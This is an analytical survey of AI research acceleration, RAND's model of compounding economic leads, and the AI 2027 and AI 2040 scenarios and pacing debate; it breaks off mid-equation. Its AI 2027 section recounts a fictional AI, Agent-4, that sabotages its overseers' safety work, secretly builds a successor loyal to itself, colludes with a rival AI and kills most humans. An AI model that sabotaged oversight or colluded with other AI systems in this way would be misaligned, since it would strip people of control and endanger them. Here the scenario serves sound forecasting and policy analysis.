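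The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

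Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

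METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes had probably mattered more at the start. AI was not yet making major contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs of this. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

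Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The public evidence is weaker. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made the faster trend visible.

The estimate still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate document,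 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Doubling a company's overall progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' speed, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Training compute also drives capability and was not growing any faster, so algorithms had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments and labor matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so labor had to become four to nine times as productive. Researchers had also been using up the easy ideas faster than before, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times.

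Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. Her figure is close to the one from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The polls are weak support, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Greenblatt's formula gives labor slightly more weight, and under it labor would have to be 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

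In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's tests of public models and add that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, according to Bot Mutiny. A test that the best models nearly always pass can't show how much better the next model is.

If the leader's pace of progress doubles while its followers' stays the same, its lead should grow. A follower that started six months behind would be nine months behind after one year and fifteen after two. But when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, after a year in which Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, it was about six months behind the American frontier, slightly less than the average lag since 2023.

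Several things could explain this. Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, making its recent pace look faster than it is, and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that. The largest gains may be in models that nobody outside the company has seen. Chinese developers have also sped up, partly by using American models to write their own code and train their own systems. If the last explanation is right, AI is already accelerating research at the frontier, and the companies selling it are passing much of the acceleration on to those behind them.

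## RAND's model of when an economic lead compounds

A follower could match the leader's AI models within months and still fall further behind economically. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Tobias Sytsma (2026), models mathematically how this could happen. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself. Barring a large outside shock, the income gap then keeps widening, and the follower can't close it in time to matter. This differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because the leader may be unable or unwilling to coerce others.

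### Three gaps

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can do any work a human can. The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's methods and AI are. The deployment gap, z, is how much more AI labor the leader has put to work. The hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centers and power. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Three equations give the yearly change in each gap.

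dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

Here y is the gap in income per person. The leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run, so the first equation uses the smaller of z and h. The table gives the other terms and the range of values Sytsma tried for each.

| Term | What it stands for | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Outside push to each gap during the head start | 0 to 1 |
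| λ₁ | How fast the technology gap shrinks (negative) or grows (positive) on its own | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| λ₂ | How fast the deployment gap shrinks on its own | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income lead speeds up hardware growth | 0.003 to 0.1 |
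| λ₃ | How fast the hardware gap shrinks on its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |

Sytsma based the range for λ₂ on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users, and the range for λ₃ on how long chip factories and data centers take to build. He had no evidence for β and ρ, so he set their ranges from no effect to a dominant one.

### When the gaps close

The model has four cases, depending on capital and hardware. Capital is fast if investors quickly fund whatever the new technology makes profitable, and slow if a country has to build up machines and buildings out of its yearly savings. Hardware is slack if it doesn't limit deployment, and binding if it does.

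In the simplest case, capital adjusts quickly and hardware is not a binding constraint. The income gap is then x + z, and only two equations matter once the head start ends.

dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z

If λ₁ is positive, the technology gap widens whatever happens to deployment, so both gaps must shrink on their own if the lead is to close. Call their decay rates a = −λ₁ and b = −λ₂. The technology gap shrinks only while ax is greater than βz, or x/z > β/a. The deployment gap shrinks only while bz is greater than ρx, or x/z < b/ρ. Both can shrink at once only if β/a is less than b/ρ, which is the same as

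ab > βρ.

For the gaps to close, the product of the decay rates has to exceed the product of the two feedbacks. Otherwise, the ratio x/z settles at a value where both gaps grow. Sytsma states the conditions as λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ, and Appendix A of his report uses the same conditions. They are equivalent to those derived here because β and ρ can't be negative.

For example, suppose each gap shrinks 20 percent a year on its own, and the leader starts about 65 percent ahead in both technology and deployment. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than ab at 0.04, so the gaps close. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09, which is more than ab, so the gaps widen. The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's.

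| Year | Weak feedback (β = ρ = 0.1) | Strong feedback (β = ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1,600 |

In this example, the leader uses more AI because its technology is better, and it learns from that use faster than the follower can copy. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. No AI improves itself in the example.

### Scarce hardware and slow capital

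When hardware is the binding constraint, the flywheel slows because the leader can no longer deploy as much AI as it wants. A different loop can then take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI on it, learns from that, and earns more. In Appendix A, the gaps close in this case if a(c − μ) > βμ, where c = −λ₃ is the decay rate of the hardware gap. In the strong-feedback example, with c also at 0.2 and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.015, so the gaps close, whereas with unlimited hardware the lead would have compounded. If μ is 0.1, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.03, so the lead widens, though the gaps take about 23 years to double. A hardware shortage therefore helps the follower unless the leader reinvests heavily enough to escape it.

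With slow capital, a productivity lead first shows up as only about 70 percent of the income gap it would eventually cause, in logarithms. The rest arrives as savings build up, and half of it takes 8 to 14 years. But slow capital doesn't change whether the gaps close. That is easy to see when hardware is slack, because capital doesn't feed back into technology or deployment. It is also true when hardware binds, where working through the algebra gives the same condition as with fast capital. (One coefficient in the appendix is slightly off for that case, with 0.7λ₁λ₃ where it should have λ₁λ₃, but this doesn't move the threshold.)

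### What happened in 4,000 runs

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges above, 500 for each combination of fast or slow capital and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Each run covered 20 years. He marked the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's growth rate would have to be about 26 percentage points higher for all 20 years to reach that ratio.

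| Head start | Lead closes, fast capital | Lead closes, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead closed, which depends on the feedbacks rather than the two sides' starting positions. Across all runs, the lead closed in about 21 percent and reached a hundredfold in about 51 percent. In the other 28 percent it was still widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

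Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a technology gap that grew on its own, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop drove the hundredfold gap in 80 runs, and the flywheel drove it in 2. According to Sytsma's essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an intelligence explosion took as little as three years.

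These shares reflect the chosen ranges more than the world. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were above zero, where the lead was bound to widen. The lead could close in at most the other 37.5 percent of runs, and it did in a little over half of those.

The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several guesses. Sytsma started from forecasts that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumed that only the leader would have it, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speedup would stay with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would fall to about 0.2. The roughly steady lag of Chinese models suggests that the technology gap has not changed much so far.

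### How much a leader learns from use

The flywheel and the hardware loop both depend on β, and economists disagree about how large it is. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models competing AI companies and finds a similar threshold. The market tips toward one winner if companies turn customers' use into training data faster than that data goes stale; otherwise, early leads fade. The paper argues that AI is crossing the threshold as companies rely more on user feedback and model-generated data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes instead that what a company learns from customers makes its model cheaper to adapt to their work but doesn't improve the underlying model. In Sytsma's terms, that would put β near zero.

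Whether an economic lead compounds probably depends on the industry. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) looks at robot makers that train on data from their own machines. A company that shares this data gives up a lasting advantage if robots keep learning from more of it, but loses very little if they soon learn most of what there is to learn. Warehouse robots may reach that point once a few thousand are in use. An AI that does scientific research might never reach it, so the leader's advantage could last much longer.

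### When the follower fights back

Sytsma then took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and let the follower respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research, its learning from use and its hardware growth. In "ecosystem containment", it keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap within 20 years.

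| Policy and type of run | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, without | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, with intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, without | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower started early and much less often if it started later. It fits less well with the other runs, where weak denial at a fivefold gap usually failed and strong denial nearly always worked. In these runs, starting strong denial later also worked about as well as starting it earlier, over the first part of the range he tested. Those figures come from only about 80 runs.

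Denial did badly against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma defined denial. Even the strong version lowered λ₁ by only 0.06, when λ₁ could be as high as 0.50. A policy that did more damage to the leader's research would have done better, though it is hard to see how a follower could impose one. American controls on chip exports are a real-world example of denial, but the leader imposes them on the follower.

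### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, so the model excludes misalignment, misuse and loss of control. This assumption fits a leader with an aligned superintelligence, but the model also applies it to the follower, whose AI may not be as reliable.

The model assumes that the two blocs don't trade goods or services and that there are no other countries to ally with. It tracks income but not military power. A follower that saw itself falling permanently behind might attack, or cut off materials the leader needs, long before the gap reached a hundredfold.

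The model also assumes constant rates. In reality, imitation might speed up as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that the gap would then grow very large but remain finite, rather than widening forever.

The assumption that AI can completely replace human labor also matters greatly. Sytsma relaxes it in Appendix B and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, because human work counts for less as AI labor grows. But this holds only if AI and humans remain fairly good substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value at which extra AI researchers were of little use without more chips, a leader with a hundred units of AI labor per human worker would have less than twice as much effective labor as a follower with one unit. In that case, the leader could still become much richer through a large technology gap, but not through a large deployment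 gap.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) uses economic growth theory to examine a similar question. For most of recent history, countries have grown at roughly constant rates, so their relative sizes have changed little. If AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and its growth may speed up as it gets larger. Suppose one economy is 20 percent larger than another and initially grows 6 percent a year while the other grows 5 percent. If each growth rate rises in proportion to output, the first economy is 1.5 times as large as the second after ten years and six times as large after sixteen.

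The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another, they would together form a larger economy and outgrow it. So a country or group of allies must start with more than half of world output for its lead to compound. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise the American share to about 70 percent, and the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

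Sytsma's model compares income per person and doesn't include Davidson's threshold of half of world output. But a hundredfold gap in income per person would bring even a small country to that threshold. A country with 1 percent of the world's people and a hundred times everyone else's income per person would produce just over half of world output.

No country can make everything it needs, least of all advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and its economy, doubling every year or faster, would soon recover. Threatening to end trade might also be enough to get the leader a favorable trade deal.

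Davidson is much less sure how to answer the objection that followers would copy the leader. The leader's companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with both the robots and the knowledge. To stop this, a government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

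Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* He repeated his 2019 argument that copying would not speed up as much as research, and added that if the leader progressed a hundred times as fast as today, a product would be obsolete by the time a rival's engineers had taken it apart. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, so copying should speed up as much as inventing. Kokotajlo was picturing a leader with the only superintelligence, while Davidson was picturing followers with AI nearly as good, so each could be right about his own case. A six-month lead might block copying until software stopped improving.

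Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about what the leader could build in those six months. Kokotajlo thought it would come to own more than half of the factories and robots that matter for further growth. Davidson doubted that the factories and robots could double every three months or less so early. He added that a monopolist like ASML could refuse a bad offer and wait six months to deal with the second-place project. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence could buy ASML, hack it or hire away its suppliers.

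Davidson also considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he thinks unlikely but surprisingly plausible. A company with $1 trillion of machinery and a nine-month lead in AI would have to double its machinery every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world before others matched its AI. When he wrote the essay, he expected machinery to double in about a year soon after human-level AI, but he later estimated that it could double faster.

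### When the fast growth ends

An income gap can widen without any of these feedbacks. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) assumes that poor countries automate their economies along the same path as rich ones, ten years later. Growth along that path speeds up to as much as 18 percent a year, so the income gap widens even though the lag stays at ten years. After 25 years, average income in poor countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

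If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stays at about fivefold. If the boost from AI fades, poor countries grow faster for a while as the boost reaches them, and the gap closes. It also closes if they can copy the new technology cheaply, but according to the essay, much of the gain from AI may come in the form of expensive machines.

Davidson thinks a leader could keep its followers from catching up by claiming most of the sun's energy, which they can't copy the way they can copy technology. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90 percent of world output when spacecraft and solar collectors made the rest usable, it could take 90 percent of the solar system's energy and keep it after everyone else had the same technology. Even this share, which only matches its share of the economy, would make a temporary lead permanent. Davidson leaves open whether other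 countries would go to war to stop it.

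## The leader's margin in AI 2027, AI 2040 and other scenarios

Sytsma gave his leader head starts of 3 to 24 months and counted how often the lead lasted. Scenario writers instead choose a single lead and work out, month by month, what companies and governments would do with it. This makes it easier to see which decisions depend on the lead, but the results are no more reliable than the lead they chose.

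### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known of these forecasts. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent. OpenBrain is the American leader, and DeepCent gets nearly all of China's AI compute once the Chinese government merges the country's efforts. In August 2027 OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, only twice China's 10 percent. American companies together have 70 percent, but most of that belongs to OpenBrain's competitors.

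OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next one. The speed-ups in the table measure how many times faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone.

| 2027 | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, speed-up of 3 | Weaker models of its own |
| February | Loses a copy of Agent-2 | Steals Agent-2 |
| March | Agent-3, speed-up of 4 | Working to run Agent-2 efficiently |
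| August | Improved Agent-3, speed-up of 25 | Speed-up of 10, two months behind |
| September | Agent-4, speed-up of 50 | Two months behind |
| November, if OpenBrain races on | Agent-5 | Three months behind |

In AI 2027, China's leaders expect only one chance to steal a model from OpenBrain, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1 at once or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. They wait, and in February 2027 hackers and spies copy Agent-2 in quick raids on many servers. OpenBrain detects the transfer but doesn't stop it. The company then closes many of its fast connections, after which copying a model would take over three months. One spy keeps passing on algorithms until the US government catches him that summer.

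In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research is 2.5 times as fast as DeepCent's in August, yet the gap is still two months in October. This is possible because a follower loses time only if it is slower than the leader was at the same stage. OpenBrain's research speed-up rises from 4 times the human pace in March to 25 times in August. If it was about 10 in June, DeepCent in August is moving as fast as OpenBrain was two months earlier. The same two months represent far more progress by then, though. At a speed-up of 50, they amount to more than eight years of algorithmic progress at the human pace.

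In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs in the autumn that Agent-4 is misaligned and is sabotaging their work. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. AI 2027 has two endings, which start with opposite 6–4 votes, so two members changing their minds would switch the story from one to the other.

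In AI 2027's race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months, and China, whose researchers are worried about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. The Chinese AI is misaligned too, and the two AIs agree on a joint successor, which kills nearly all humans in 2030. The United States is ahead throughout, but its lead doesn't help because nobody there controls the AI.

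In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. DeepCent starts to catch up, so in November the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. In December the two companies' AIs are about equally capable, but the extra chips put OpenBrain ahead again. By February 2028 its AI speeds up research 200 times, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's.

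In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, in April 2028. DeepCent is close behind with a misaligned one, and the two AIs bargain. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, and DeepCent's AI gets the rest in return for betraying the Chinese government. Safer-4 always has a rival, and it does well mainly because it has more chips.

### What the authors have revised

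The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that accepts donations (*About Us*), and its influence depends on its reputation for forecasting, but it has publicly graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The project also concluded that AI had been speeding up research less at the start of the scenario than it had assumed.

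AI 2027 forecast that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind in mid-2026. In August its authors called that "basically right", and it was still about right in October. They also thought their forecast of 12 percent for China's share of world compute was reasonable.

AI 2027 predicted that China would merge its AI companies by mid-2026, but this had not happened by August, and an advisory that American security agencies published in September still listed six separate Chinese companies. Stolen weights are also central to AI 2027, whereas the known copying has mostly been distillation. In the scenario, OpenBrain prevents much distillation by keeping Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself.

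The speed-up in AI progress may now be ahead of AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches a fourfold speed-up in algorithmic progress in March 2027. AI Futures Project counted that as roughly a doubling of the overall pace, because growth in compute provides the other half of progress. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic, which came out after AI Futures Project's August grading, was also about a doubling. But METR's range was wide, and it did not credit all of the gain to AI, so the actual speed-up may only be level with the scenario.

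### Forecasting the leader with the AI Futures Model

The authors now make their forecasts with a mathematical tool, the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The authors' favorite way to date it starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u today, doubles (after subtracting 1) every d months, and has to reach U, the wait in months is

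d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. These give log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings, and a wait of 21 months. The table shows how the wait changes with other values he mentioned.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (roughly his lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
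| 2 (his central estimate) | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 (average from a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | 9 months | Spring 2027 |

The full model adds the growth of compute and the effect of AI on research itself. It can also date the milestone from the length of the tasks AI can complete, or from the leading company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. However, the authors picked the inputs for each method and admit they may have been subconsciously biased toward their earlier views. A third author thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent.

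AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. OpenBrain reaches the equivalent stage in early 2027. In August the project also added to its model the time it takes to train a new AI after finding a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. When progress is slower, a lead of a few months gives a smaller advantage in capability. The model forecasts only the leading company's progress, so estimating the size of the lead requires a separate estimate of the follower's progress.

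### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise be built in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040, so neither has a lead over the other.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, describes the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The writers assume that American leaders make only good decisions, but they try to make everyone else behave realistically, which includes cheating. China has a reason to accept the deal because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

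The agreement that America and China make in 2029 relies on chips being hard to hide. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones, and all are in countries that America or China can influence. Inspectors follow every new chip from the factory. Investigators trace existing chips through sales records and would find an estimated 98.5 percent of them. Both countries then move their chips to data centers that the other side can monitor. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of the first monitoring equipment at under $10 billion and the continuing cost at 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center.

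Companies keep training better models, up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Between then and 2040, billions of copies of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centers. When the governments are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them control over things like nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

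The delay can't last forever. Treaties lapse, and New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lapsed in 2026. Chips and algorithms also keep improving until a university could train a dangerous AI. And one side might be secretly building its own superintelligence with the 1.5 percent of its chips that inspectors never found.

A hidden Chinese project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with roughly 100 million doing AI research openly. AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. It estimates a less than 10 percent chance that such a project would both stay undetected and move fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader replied that China might gain from cheating even if its project failed, because the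 deal would still have slowed America down.

The faster algorithms improve, the less safe the margin is. The hidden project has 200 times fewer chips, so it can match a model that used all of the open projects' research chips once algorithms are 200 times as efficient. That takes three years at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, 4.8 years at a threefold gain, and more than ten years only if the gain stays below about 1.7-fold. The open projects would keep adding chips until the pause, which would lengthen all these times, but they would then stay at the ceiling for five years while the hidden project continued.

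Plan A therefore slows algorithmic progress and gets most of its gains from more compute. Its rules also steer companies toward improvements that are hard to copy or that work only at large scale. But the plan requires companies to publish their research, so anything they discover also reaches a hidden project.

Readers on LessWrong disputed this choice. One wanted to license AI researchers, as governments do with nuclear weapons experts, and punish them for spreading advances. This reader feared someone would otherwise publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another asked what would then stop the American and Chinese governments, which would both know the method, from each running it in secret. Kokotajlo thought secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to stricter limits if they had political support.

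According to the interview summary, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

### Aschenbrenner and Anthropic on keeping the lead

Two years earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued for the opposite policy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in that war and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner had just started an investment firm focused on advanced AI, so he stood to gain if others shared his expectations.

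Aschenbrenner thought the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could decide whether superintelligence was safe. With a two-year lead, America could spend six months on alignment during an intelligence explosion, but with only two months it would race ahead without stopping. He expected the American lead in algorithms to become equivalent to a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. At a sixfold gain per year, that is a lead of 15 to 31 months. He also warned that the labs' poor security would let China steal those algorithms and match American models.

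The American lead over China of about half a year in 2026 is far shorter than the one Leopold Aschenbrenner thought America could have. China got this close partly by distilling American models and publishing its own work, not only through the theft he emphasized. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, and the rest open or too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, would fade.

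Aschenbrenner considered a treaty during the race fanciful because, if a few months' lead is decisive, each side will fear that the other is secretly preparing to break out, and so break out first. He wanted America to win a clear lead and then offer China a deal. Plan A agrees that trust won't work, but argues that monitoring chips would turn those few months into more than ten years. The two therefore disagree mostly about how quickly a cheater could succeed.

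Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues that America and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes China's access to American chips in foreign data centers, and curbs distillation. China then has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028. In the second, the United States does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

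Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and it recommends policies that would hamper them and promote American exports. It argues that a close race pressures companies to cut safety testing. Its case for the longer lead is mostly about chips. It cites estimates that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

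If both sides make the same sixfold gains each year, an 11-fold compute advantage is worth about 16 months, which is within Anthropic's range. But 11 is a ratio between countries, and Parrack's estimate of 3.5 for a leading American lab against its Chinese counterpart gives only about eight months. To get a 12-month lead from chips alone, the leading lab would need six times its rival's compute, and a 24-month lead would take 36 times.

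Anthropic also wrote that most gains in AI capability have historically come from more compute. Kaplan said in December that recent gains came mostly from algorithms. Both could be true of different periods, but if Kaplan's newer statement is right, a long lead is harder to lock in, because a follower can copy an algorithm but not a data center.

### The inputs that decide the outcome

These scenarios differ mainly in four inputs. Aschenbrenner gave no single set of figures, so the table leaves him out.

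| Input | *AI 2027* | Plan A | Anthropic's first scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's margin | 2 months over DeepCent | Over 10 years, over a hidden project | 12 to 24 months over China |
| Time for safety work | About 3 months | About 5 years | Not stated |
| Leader's compute relative to follower's | 2 to 1, later 5 to 1 | About 200 to 1 | About 11 to 1 |
| What reaches the follower | One stolen model and many algorithms | All published research | Little, once the loopholes close |

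In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain spends three months on safety work. It stops using Agent-4 in October 2027, and in January 2028 the aligned replacement, Safer-2, is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

| OpenBrain's lead in October 2027 | Position in January 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2 months (as in the scenario) | 1 month behind |
| 3 months | Level |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead |
| 12 months | 9 months ahead |

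AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a six-month lead in mid-2026, before China steals Agent-2. If the theft had failed and DeepCent had stayed six months behind, OpenBrain could have made its AI safe and still been in front, without the president taking over five other companies' projects. The committee's main argument for continuing with Agent-4 would also have been much weaker, and its members, who voted 6–4 to race, might well have voted to slow down.

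The result depends just as much on how long the safety work takes. If Safer-2 had needed seven months, even a six-month lead would have left OpenBrain a month behind.

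## What a leader loses by slowing down: the 2026 pacing debate

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety work took three months, so the company needed a lead longer than that to stay in front. In 2026 American companies began to argue about the same choice between taking time for safety work and staying ahead. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately running frontier AI research below full speed. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips,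 had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier.

Anyone who wants to slow down has to answer the objection about China, which is how much of the American lead would disappear, and how fast, if American companies held back and Chinese ones didn't.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its raw lead

AI Futures Project estimated America's raw lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. The equation behind Gan's model shows how both estimates can be true.

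Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower. The follower closes it in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, a. Diffusion, meaning everything it picks up from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. The follower's speed is

a + δG.

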